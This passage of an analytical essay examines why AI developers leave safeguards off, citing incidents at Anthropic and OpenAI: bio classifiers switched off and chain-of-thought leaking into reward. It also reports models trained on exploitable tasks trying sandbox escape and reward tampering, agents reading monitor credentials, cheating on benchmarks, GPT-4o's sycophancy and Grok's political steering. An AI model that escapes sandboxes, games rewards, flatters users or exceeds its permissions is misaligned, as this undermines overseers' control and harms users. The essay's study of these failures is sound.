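The same pattern appears in training at Anthropic. Automated monitors flagged training tasks that rewarded cheating or that a model couldn't complete honestly. Human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. These mistakes were in addition to the company's backlog of unvetted tasks.

To test the effect of such tasks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack outside systems and tamper with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment can't show how much harm faulty tasks did in ordinary training, where they made up a smaller share. But it suggests that vetting tasks prevents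 serious harm, and that wrongly dismissing a flag does real harm.

Both companies have also accidentally let a model's reasoning affect its reward, which can make chain-of-thought monitoring less reliable. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three cases at Anthropic:

- With Claude Opus 4, the company seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to keep the reasoning out of the reward.
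- With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training samples, mostly near the end of training.
- Another error affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and about 8% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview.

In a fourth, later case, Anthropic estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an article carried by Webull. The company aims to get the share below 0.1%.

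Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken about two weeks of work. It describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as speculation, but a simple calculation supports the first estimate. If 8% of episodes are faulty, an inspector who checks 100 random episodes and can recognise the fault has a 99.98% chance of finding at least one. For the smaller error, which affected 0.01% of episodes, the same inspection would have had only about a 1% chance.

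Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. It turned out that OpenAI had accidentally let the reasoning affect the reward when training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's evidence resolved most of Redwood Research's concerns, but Redwood still saw a roughly 3% chance that the training had taught the models to leave out signs of misaligned goals. OpenAI had a policy against such training and staff who worked to uphold it, yet neither the company nor outsiders could tell that the policy had failed until someone built a detector.

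### Eleven months without a biological-weapons filter

Perhaps the clearest lapse at Anthropic involved the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

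About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable threat actors that Anthropic worries about. The company later used a model to search the exchanges for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke bad answers. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

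The gap therefore probably did no harm, but the case meets every part of the definition of neglect. Anthropic had the classifiers and relied on them in its public products, but left them off for a group of people the size of a town. Its February 2026 risk report hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about.

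### Measurement, oversight or cost

| Lapse | Explanation the company gives | Motive that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies ran hacking tests without classifiers | Classifiers would hide what the model can do | Measurement |
| OpenAI didn't run reasoning monitors on the tests | Monitoring had focused on internal coding | Oversight, possibly cost |
| OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue | Weak procedures for escalating concerns | Oversight or haste |
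| Anthropic's tests had open internet access | Misunderstanding with a partner | Oversight |
| Anthropic kept faulty training tasks in use | Vetting fell behind, and reviewers dismissed flags | Haste, possibly cost |
| Both companies exposed reasoning to the reward | Technical errors | Oversight |
| Anthropic left biological classifiers off | An internal setting switched them off | Oversight |

Measuring how well a model can hack is a good reason to switch off classifiers that block hacking, and OpenAI (2026) gave this reason in its first statement on the breach. But some other safeguards can stay on without interfering with the measurement. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't change the score unless someone stops the run. A model told to attack only certain machines can still show how well it attacks them. Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners for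 both safeguards. The need to measure hacking ability therefore justified removing the classifiers, but not relying on isolation with so little backup.

Most of the other lapses look more like oversights than attempts to save money, because many of the missing precautions would have cost little, and a company trying to save money would have cut expensive safeguards first. Adding a sentence to a prompt to say which systems are off limits takes almost no effort, and Anthropic thinks this would probably have prevented some of its incidents. Checking whether a test environment can reach the internet is also quick.

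A similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute also counts against a purely commercial explanation. In the institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while running without its cybersecurity safeguards. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. The institute is a government body with no product to launch, so competition for customers can't explain why it ran the test that way. Evaluators seem to have underestimated what these models would do.

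Neither company names competition as a cause, but both provide evidence that safeguards are costly, which supports premise 2. In its first statement, OpenAI said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and it later reported significant costs and delays from its repairs. OpenAI had therefore been saving something by going without these controls, but this doesn't show that it left them off for that reason.

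The companies' silence about competition is weak evidence that it played no part. Axios reports that by the time OpenAI published its findings, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it over the incident and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A company in that position has good reason not to write that it skipped a safeguard to save money. A company's first explanation may also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but later concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Minutes of budget meetings or messages about launch dates would be much better evidence of motive, but neither company has published any.

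Haste is also hard to separate from cost. Anthropic's backlog of unvetted training tasks was partly a choice, since the company could have slowed down before its April freeze. Redwood Research suspects that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, with nobody responsible for keeping reasoning out of the reward in all of them. It also notes that Anthropic didn't rely much on readable reasoning in its case for safety, so protecting its readability was not a top priority. A company with limited staff has to decide which mistakes to look for, and incentives can influence that decision even if nobody decides to neglect a safeguard.

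The incidents therefore support the prediction in premise 4 that developers leave working techniques off or apply them only partially. They give much less support to the claim that externalities and competition are the cause. The cause matters because a company can fix an oversight once it learns of it, but a gap that saves money is likely to come back when attention moves elsewhere. Anthropic's repeated leaks of reasoning into the reward show that even an apparently simple mistake can return.

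### Why internal models get fewer safeguards

All of these lapses happened in tests, in training or on contractor platforms, not in products that customers use. Premise 3 predicts this pattern, since customers can't reward a safeguard they never encounter. But the pattern also reflects where the companies looked. Incidents in tests led them to search their test records, and a different search might have found different gaps.

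Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, believes the problem is common. At a briefing on 29 September, Chan said that models inside AI companies haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents but did not name one. These remarks are an informed judgment and don't include a count of how often this happens.

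OpenAI's technical report agrees that research work often lacks the protections that customers get, including classifiers and safety training. One reason is that developers designed many of these protections to stop misuse by outsiders. Employees seem to need less supervision than anonymous customers, so a company that worries mainly about malicious users will see little reason to apply the same filters to its own research. In the 2026 incidents, however, the staff had no harmful intent, and the danger came from the models.

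Full safeguard coverage is also harder to achieve, and to confirm, in research than in a product. A company can send every conversation with its public chatbot through one set of safeguards. But its researchers run many experimental versions of a model in different environments, each with its own settings, and any of those settings can be wrong.

A company has to finish its tests before it releases a model publicly, so a model that is never released can miss some of them. Anthropic has an unreleased system called Model 2 that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and that the company has no plans to release it. According to The Next Web, Model 2 has not been through the full set of pre-release tests. The research model behind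 most of the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release either.

In the earlier formula, v + sh > c, the commercial value v is often close to zero inside the company, because a safer research run doesn't make a product more attractive. But the developer's own share of the harm, s, may be larger than for a public product, because a misbehaving internal model is already close to the company's own systems. In July, OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool meant to monitor the agents.

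## What companies promise and what they can be shown to do

Most of the detailed evidence about switched-off safeguards comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which investigated their own incidents and published their findings. Outsiders would need every developer's records of coverage and fidelity to measure the industry's adoption gap (the difference between the techniques available and those in use), but they rarely see such records. The groups that rate AI companies therefore rely mainly on what the companies publish, much of which is promises.

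### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies from the United States, China and Europe. The July 2026 index is the fourth from the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey, to which five replied. Seven outside experts then used the evidence, which covers 37 indicators, to grade the companies from A to F in six domains. Each expert graded only some domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. The table shows the overall results and the grades in three domains.

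| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Information sharing | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D | C- | F |
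| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D- | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | D- | F | F |

"Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, safeguards in products and real incidents. "Existential safety" covers preparation for systems that could match or exceed human abilities, including how a company monitors and controls models its own staff use.

No company scored above C+. Four grades have fallen since the previous edition, and only Meta's has risen. Cumming (2025) judged the industry similarly when announcing that previous edition in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

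No company had run human uplift trials on the models under review. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal deployment, and it indicated that staff had used the model widely for some time before that testing finished.

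The index's reviewers can also sometimes compare a company's promises with its conduct. Whistleblowing policies matter because employees may be the only people who know that a monitor is off. Anthropic and OpenAI have published theirs, and Meta and Google DeepMind have disclosed parts of theirs. The reviewers judged that the treatment of people who spoke up at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match company policy. They were harshest about Meta, which had enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

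### Why a silent company scores badly

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell a company with poor safeguards from one that has good safeguards but doesn't disclose them. For example, the institute can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely say. It also has to assume that official company reports are true.

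The scoring method makes this a serious weakness. Only the current-harms domain deals mainly with demonstrated outcomes, and it counts for a sixth of the overall score. Information sharing counts for another sixth, and the other four domains depend heavily on documents.

A company that applies every safeguard carefully but publishes nothing might still get an A (4.0) for current harms, because outsiders can test its products. If the reviewers find no evidence for anything else and give it an F (0) in the other five domains, its overall score is 0.67, about the same as xAI's. Another company might get an F for current harms because its products do a lot of harm, but a B+ (3.3) in every other domain because its paperwork is excellent. Its overall score would be 2.75, higher than Anthropic's.

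Real companies are less extreme. Journalists uncover some of what companies leave out, and a company would find it hard to describe safety tests in detail without having run any. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received their best grade for information sharing and their worst for existential safety. One possible reason is that publishing documents is easier than controlling advanced systems.

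Disclosure also varies for reasons unrelated to how careful a company is. American and European companies commonly publish voluntary safety policies, whereas Chinese companies work under different laws and standards. The institute briefed its reviewers on Chinese regulation to reduce the resulting bias. Mistral releases its model weights, so its customers can build in whatever controls they need, and it told Axios that the index penalises this approach (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but Mistral has no safety framework, and releasing weights doesn't stop a company from publishing one.

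Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Reviewers with other views might have given every company a higher grade, though it is less clear that they would have ranked the companies differently.

The index may affect the behaviour it measures. The Future of Life Institute hopes that public comparison will make companies worry about their reputations and so counteract the pressure to put profit first. If this works, companies will improve whatever earns a better grade. Publishing a policy takes much less work than monitoring every training run, so part of the improvement may be in written policies rather than in safeguards. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is designed to measure disclosure, so a rise in its scores would be even weaker evidence that companies had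 applied more safeguards.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A safety framework can also permit a company to relax its safeguards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined this problem for GovAI in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published frameworks. At least six of these explicitly or implicitly considered marginal risk relative to competitors, the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already create.

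| Company and date of framework | What the framework provides |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It may lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It must then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must confirm this rigorously, announce the change and not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. |
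| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may lower security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model counts as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models with downloadable weights. |
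| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI give detailed reasons. Anthropic argues in its 2025 policy that, in such a case, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This argument makes sense in some situations. For example, if a terrorist can get the same help from an equally capable model with no filter, a second company's filter costs money and inconveniences legitimate customers without protecting many people.

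However, Williams and colleagues point out that a company would have to establish three things before relying on this argument:

1. The competitor's model has passed the danger threshold. This is hard to judge even for a company's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.
2. The competitor lacks equivalent safeguards. Companies may keep some of their safeguards confidential, and outsiders can't detect all of them by using the model.
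3. Relaxing would not meaningfully increase total risk. For misuse, this requires that criminals know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both models together.

The third condition is least plausible for accidents. Someone who gets dangerous health advice from a chatbot wasn't looking for the least safe product, so each company that relaxes its safeguards exposes its own users to more danger. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

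### How one relaxation can lead to the next

Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all users. Between them, their models would produce 1,000 dangerous answers a month without safeguards, in proportion to their share of users. At first each company blocks 95%, so 50 dangerous answers reach users. Then:

1. D launches a model whose safeguards block only 60%.
2. C decides that people it refuses can simply go to D. It cuts its own rate to 65%, which is still more protective than D's.
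3. B had considered D too small to matter. But now two competitors have weaker safeguards, so B cuts its rate to 70%.
4. A is the only company still paying for full protection, and it cuts its rate to 75%.

| After the change by | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | D blocks | Dangerous answers reaching users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 95% | 95% | 95% | 60% | 85 |
| C | 95% | 95% | 65% | 60% | 145 |
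| B | 95% | 70% | 65% | 60% | 220 |
| A | 75% | 70% | 65% | 60% | 300 |

Dangerous answers have increased sixfold, although every company that followed D can truthfully claim to be more careful than D. OpenAI's framework similarly requires its safeguards to stay "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". This condition limits how far safeguards can fall only while D stays at 60%. If D or a new competitor drops to 40%, the others may cut their safeguards again.

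The figures are invented and are based on the assumption that users stay with their company. If everyone who wanted dangerous answers had already moved to D, the later cuts would do much less harm, and the companies' reasoning would be sound.

Williams and colleagues warn that safeguards can also weaken gradually, which is the danger Vredenburgh saw in banks' shrinking cash reserves. If four companies each relax their safeguards three times, and each change raises the total risk by only 10%, the risk more than triples (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1).

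Williams and colleagues cite no case of a company using one of these clauses, so the danger was still hypothetical when they wrote. But the companies themselves connect competition with safeguards in the clauses, so there is no need to infer their motives.

### Anthropic's retreat from pausing alone

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has gradually come to depend more on what competitors do. Williams and colleagues trace the first steps in this change. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

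Version 3.0, from February 2026, went further. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, it replaced Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own if necessary with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

Anthropic's framework still received the highest grade of any company's, a B-. Reviewers praised it for having detailed definitions and thresholds, an officer responsible for carrying it out, and a provision for outside reviews. A company can therefore improve its procedures while weakening the commitment they are meant to support.

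The reviewers found that Meta, like Anthropic, had backslid, that OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The institute points out that such a pause would require several well-resourced companies in countries including the United States and China to stop together on terms they could verify. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause.

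Companies have a reasonable case for making a pause conditional on what other developers do. In Gan's model of three labs, a lab that slows down alone removes only its own contribution to the danger. Carlsmith worried that the least cautious developers could end up with the most powerful systems, and a company that keeps a promise to pause whatever others do could let those developers take the lead.

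In Fudenberg and Koh's models, however, conditional restraint depends on firms quickly seeing what their rivals do. AI companies can't reliably see which safeguards a competitor uses, as the first two steps of the check by Williams and colleagues show. A company might relax its own safeguards because it wrongly believes a competitor has done so. An unconditional promise avoids this problem, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a two-firm race, one firm's binding commitment to safety made the other more careful. A firm that may drop its commitment when its rival speeds up can't rely on this effect.

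### Two Google models that cheat at very different rates

Tests by outsiders depend much less on what a company discloses. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each of the 20 models faces 25 scenarios, with five attempts at each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

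| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences near the top may be due to chance. For Claude Opus 5.5, the range of statistical uncertainty is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between Google's best and worst results is far too large to be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

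One explanation is that Google applied its techniques unevenly, which would be an adoption gap within a single company. Google presumably knows something about how to reduce cheating, since it trained one model that cheated in only 8% of runs, but it may have spent less effort on the other model.

The models may also differ for reasons other than effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash appears, judging by its version number, to belong to an earlier generation, and Google may have learned to reduce cheating only afterwards. Anthropic's results fit that explanation, since its cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. A less capable model may also fail more often when it works honestly, which gives it more occasions to cheat, or it may learn less from the same training.

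Comparing models within one generation helps a little. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so age alone probably doesn't explain all of Google's variation. OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models had nearly identical rates, which shows that a developer can keep cheating rare in more than one model of a family. But that doesn't show whether Google tried equally hard with each of its models. Google's training records would be much better evidence. It would also help to compare how often two models cheat on tasks that both can complete honestly.

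Another Gray Swan test gives reason to doubt that Google was simply careless. It measured resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to take control of an agent by hiding instructions in material it will read. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant. Google may have concentrated on a different hazard from OpenAI and Anthropic, or its methods may have worked better against this one.

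A measured cheating rate also depends partly on what the tester tells the model and how cheating is detected. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs when nothing in the instructions prohibited it, and in 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. The UK AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

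Gray Swan's figures are therefore good evidence that models from different developers behave very differently and that low cheating rates are achievable, but only weak evidence that the developers with high rates neglected a technique they had. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks.

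### What deployers can add

A business that builds on a model inherits the model's tendencies and decides which safeguards to add, so its choice of model can matter a great deal. If Gray Swan's rates carried over to ordinary work, a business that gave an agent 1,000 tasks a month could expect about 8 cases of cheating with GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. If strict instructions reduced cheating by the same proportion as in Dreadnode's experiment, about 160 of the Gemini cases would remain, 20 times as many as with GPT-6.2 Astra without those instructions.

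A deployer can easily instruct a model not to cheat, but can't assume that the instruction will work. In Dreadnode's experiment, four of the 22 models cheated more often when told not to, and eight still completed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions. A business would have to test the instruction on the model it uses, and many small businesses may lack the expertise to do so. Faisal quotes Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter on what they need from a developer: "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default."

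Better-established precautions are available for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) sets out ten principles for managing them, drawing on the practices of leading developers. For example, an agent should have only the permissions its task requires, its owner should be able to trace its actions and interrupt it, and a person should oversee it. Some of these practices are mature and have ready-made tools, but researchers are still developing methods for managing many interacting agents.

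The existence of a tool doesn't show that businesses use it, and it is easy to lose track of who is responsible for safety. The Singapore Consensus divides responsibility among developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and concludes that none of them can make an agent safe alone. A developer may expect the deployer to limit an agent's permissions while the deployer assumes that the developer has made the agent safe. Mistral's defence of its open models depends on customers adding the controls they need, and the models' flexibility doesn't protect customers who don't add them.

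Deployers have a commercial reason to take care. According to the Singapore Consensus, uncertainty about whether agents are reliable and secure has become a barrier to adopting them, so better safeguards could let a business use agents for more of its work. Like developers, deployers have less commercial incentive to prevent harm to strangers.

### Methods that competitors cannot copy

A developer can neglect only a technique that it has. If a company invents a good safeguard and keeps it secret, even conscientious competitors will go without it. Williams and colleagues list three reasons for keeping safeguards confidential: competition, security and confidentiality obligations.

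Security can be a good reason to withhold details, since publishing exactly how a filter works may help people evade it. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. But a company can often share the general method and its results without revealing the details an attacker would need.

Competition gives developers a less desirable reason to keep a safeguard secret. In the formula v + sh > c, the safeguard's commercial value, v, may depend on competitors not having it. The monitor in the earlier example is worth running only because some customers value it. If the developer publishes the method and competitors adopt it, those customers no longer have a reason to prefer its product, and its gain of $1 million a year becomes a loss of $4 million. A developer that considers only its own finances will therefore keep the method secret, even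 though each competitor that adopted it might prevent another $30 million of harm.

Commercially valuable safeguards may not spread by themselves, because a company that adopts a safeguard for its commercial value may decline to share it for the same reason. Reinforcement learning from human feedback did spread widely, but its inventors published the basic method before a large industry was built on it.

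Secrecy can hurt a careful company's grade in the safety index, and it also makes the competitor clauses more dangerous. A competitor that can't see the company's safeguards may wrongly conclude that there aren't any and weaken its own.

The Singapore Consensus is more optimistic about sharing. It argues that companies and countries have a common interest in research on managing AI risks, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property, and that they can often agree on priorities and share much of what they learn with little downside. The exception for intellectual property is important because the safeguards that make a product better are likely to be the ones a company considers sensitive.

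### Incidents that existing methods could have prevented

The Singapore Consensus concludes that "many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods". It adds that better methods won't be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to adopt good practices and face more accountability. The paper followed a meeting in May 2026, and its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

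Its discussion of sexual abuse material gives the clearest example. The contributors consider the science comparatively mature and say the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and making safeguards hard for users to remove. Developers can, for instance, filter abusive images out of training data and use classifiers to detect them. Yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that people had used its Grok model to produce such material on a large scale, as well as fake nude images of real people, including minors. The reviewers did not establish which safeguards xAI had not used, but other companies' products show that a developer can do better.

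The statement about preventable incidents is limited evidence. It is a collective judgement in an executive summary, with no count of the incidents or of the methods that would have stopped them. "Preventable" could also cover anything from a filter that would certainly have blocked the harm to a monitor that might have led someone to intervene. But the developers' own employees contributed to the statement, so it doesn't come only from the industry's critics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's later reviews of their 2026 incidents also support it, because both companies found existing safeguards that would have blocked or flagged much of the misconduct.

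The same experts also see problems beyond adoption. They warn that people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Even a developer that applied every available technique to everything its systems do would need better techniques to deal with those dangers.

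## When the techniques serve the developer's own ends

Developer misuse means using a disciplinary technique for an end other than the safety that the developer says it serves. Safety here includes honesty and even-handedness, because developers advertise these as part of a model's good behaviour. A developer that misuses a technique can apply it to everything its systems do and still protect nobody.

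A developer can misuse these techniques in three ways. It may use them for the wrong goal, for example by training a model to flatter users or favor a political position. It may hide the signs of a fault without fixing it. Or it may use a technique's results mainly as publicity. Flattery may keep customers, political bias may please an owner or a government, and hiding the signs of a fault may let the developer launch on schedule.

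### How the same training can teach honesty or flattery

In reinforcement learning, the developer decides what to reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines many reward signals. These reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with OpenAI's published rules and popular with users. The weight on each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

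Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The table shows the total reward under different invented weights.

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

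Training favours flattery once approval carries more than about 43% of the weight. The algorithm and the two answers are the same in every row.

Flattery can also arise when nobody means to reward it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) explains that the people who rank a model's answers during training tend to prefer agreeable ones, so the model learns to agree with users in general, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers also write rules about what makes a good answer to a political question, including when the model should take a side, and raters apply those rules to tens of thousands of prompts. A developer that wanted to promote one party's views could use the same procedure.

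Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. Scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, then asked for an opinion and pressed for a direct answer. All six systems agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but they differed widely on abortion. GPT, for example, agreed with every user, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any of them. Since every system could adapt to the user, Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a matter of policy rather than inability.

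### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could be dangerous for people who used the model for mental health support.

The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

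Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no pre-release test for it. Its other tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update.

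The trial with users was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's trials measure, among other things, how often people press thumbs-up, and the training had just begun to reward that kind of feedback. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in such a trial.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

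OpenAI's published rules discourage sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update within days, so the flattery seems to have come from a badly chosen training target rather than a plan. It would have become misuse if OpenAI had understood what the update did and kept it because users liked it. The episode does show why a company might be tempted to do that, because the worse model did better on the ratings a company would normally use to judge its product.

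### Political steering in Grok

The case against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is stronger. xAI says that its chatbot Grok is committed to "political neutrality", but in 2025 it repeatedly changed Grok's system prompt in ways that moved the chatbot's answers towards Musk's views. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters recreated earlier versions of Grok from its old prompts and asked each one 41 political questions. By 11 July the changes had moved more than half the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the *Times* passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes.

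Grok's answers about whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016 changed between May and July. In May, it declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June, it answered that right-wing violence tended to be more deadly, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, xAI had prompted Grok to be "politically incorrect", and it now answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. Fortune (2025) reported that users noticed the shift to the right and that one expert attributed it to the new prompt.

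A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, which is good evidence that the instructions caused the slant. The instructions also had effects that xAI apparently didn't want. In early July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction.

The company steered Grok with written instructions, which are quicker and cheaper to change than a model's training. Because the company advertised the chatbot as neutral, steering it this way fits the definition of misuse, at least if a system prompt counts as a disciplinary technique. Developers treat it as one when they use a system prompt to keep a model within its permissions.

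Later studies also found that Grok stood out on some issues. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, using 77 kinds of writing task. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that only Grok deviated significantly, on migration, crime and gender. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, Grok 4.3 agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, whereas Grok 3 had accommodated both.

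However, other evidence suggests that xAI's control was limited, or that it steered Grok on only a few topics:

- Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer studied models released by late summer 2025. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. As *AI’s Political Architecture* notes, the raters judged Grok the most left-wing.
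- The *Washington Post* found in 2026 that Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, more often than it gave only right-leaning ones. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matched Musk's.
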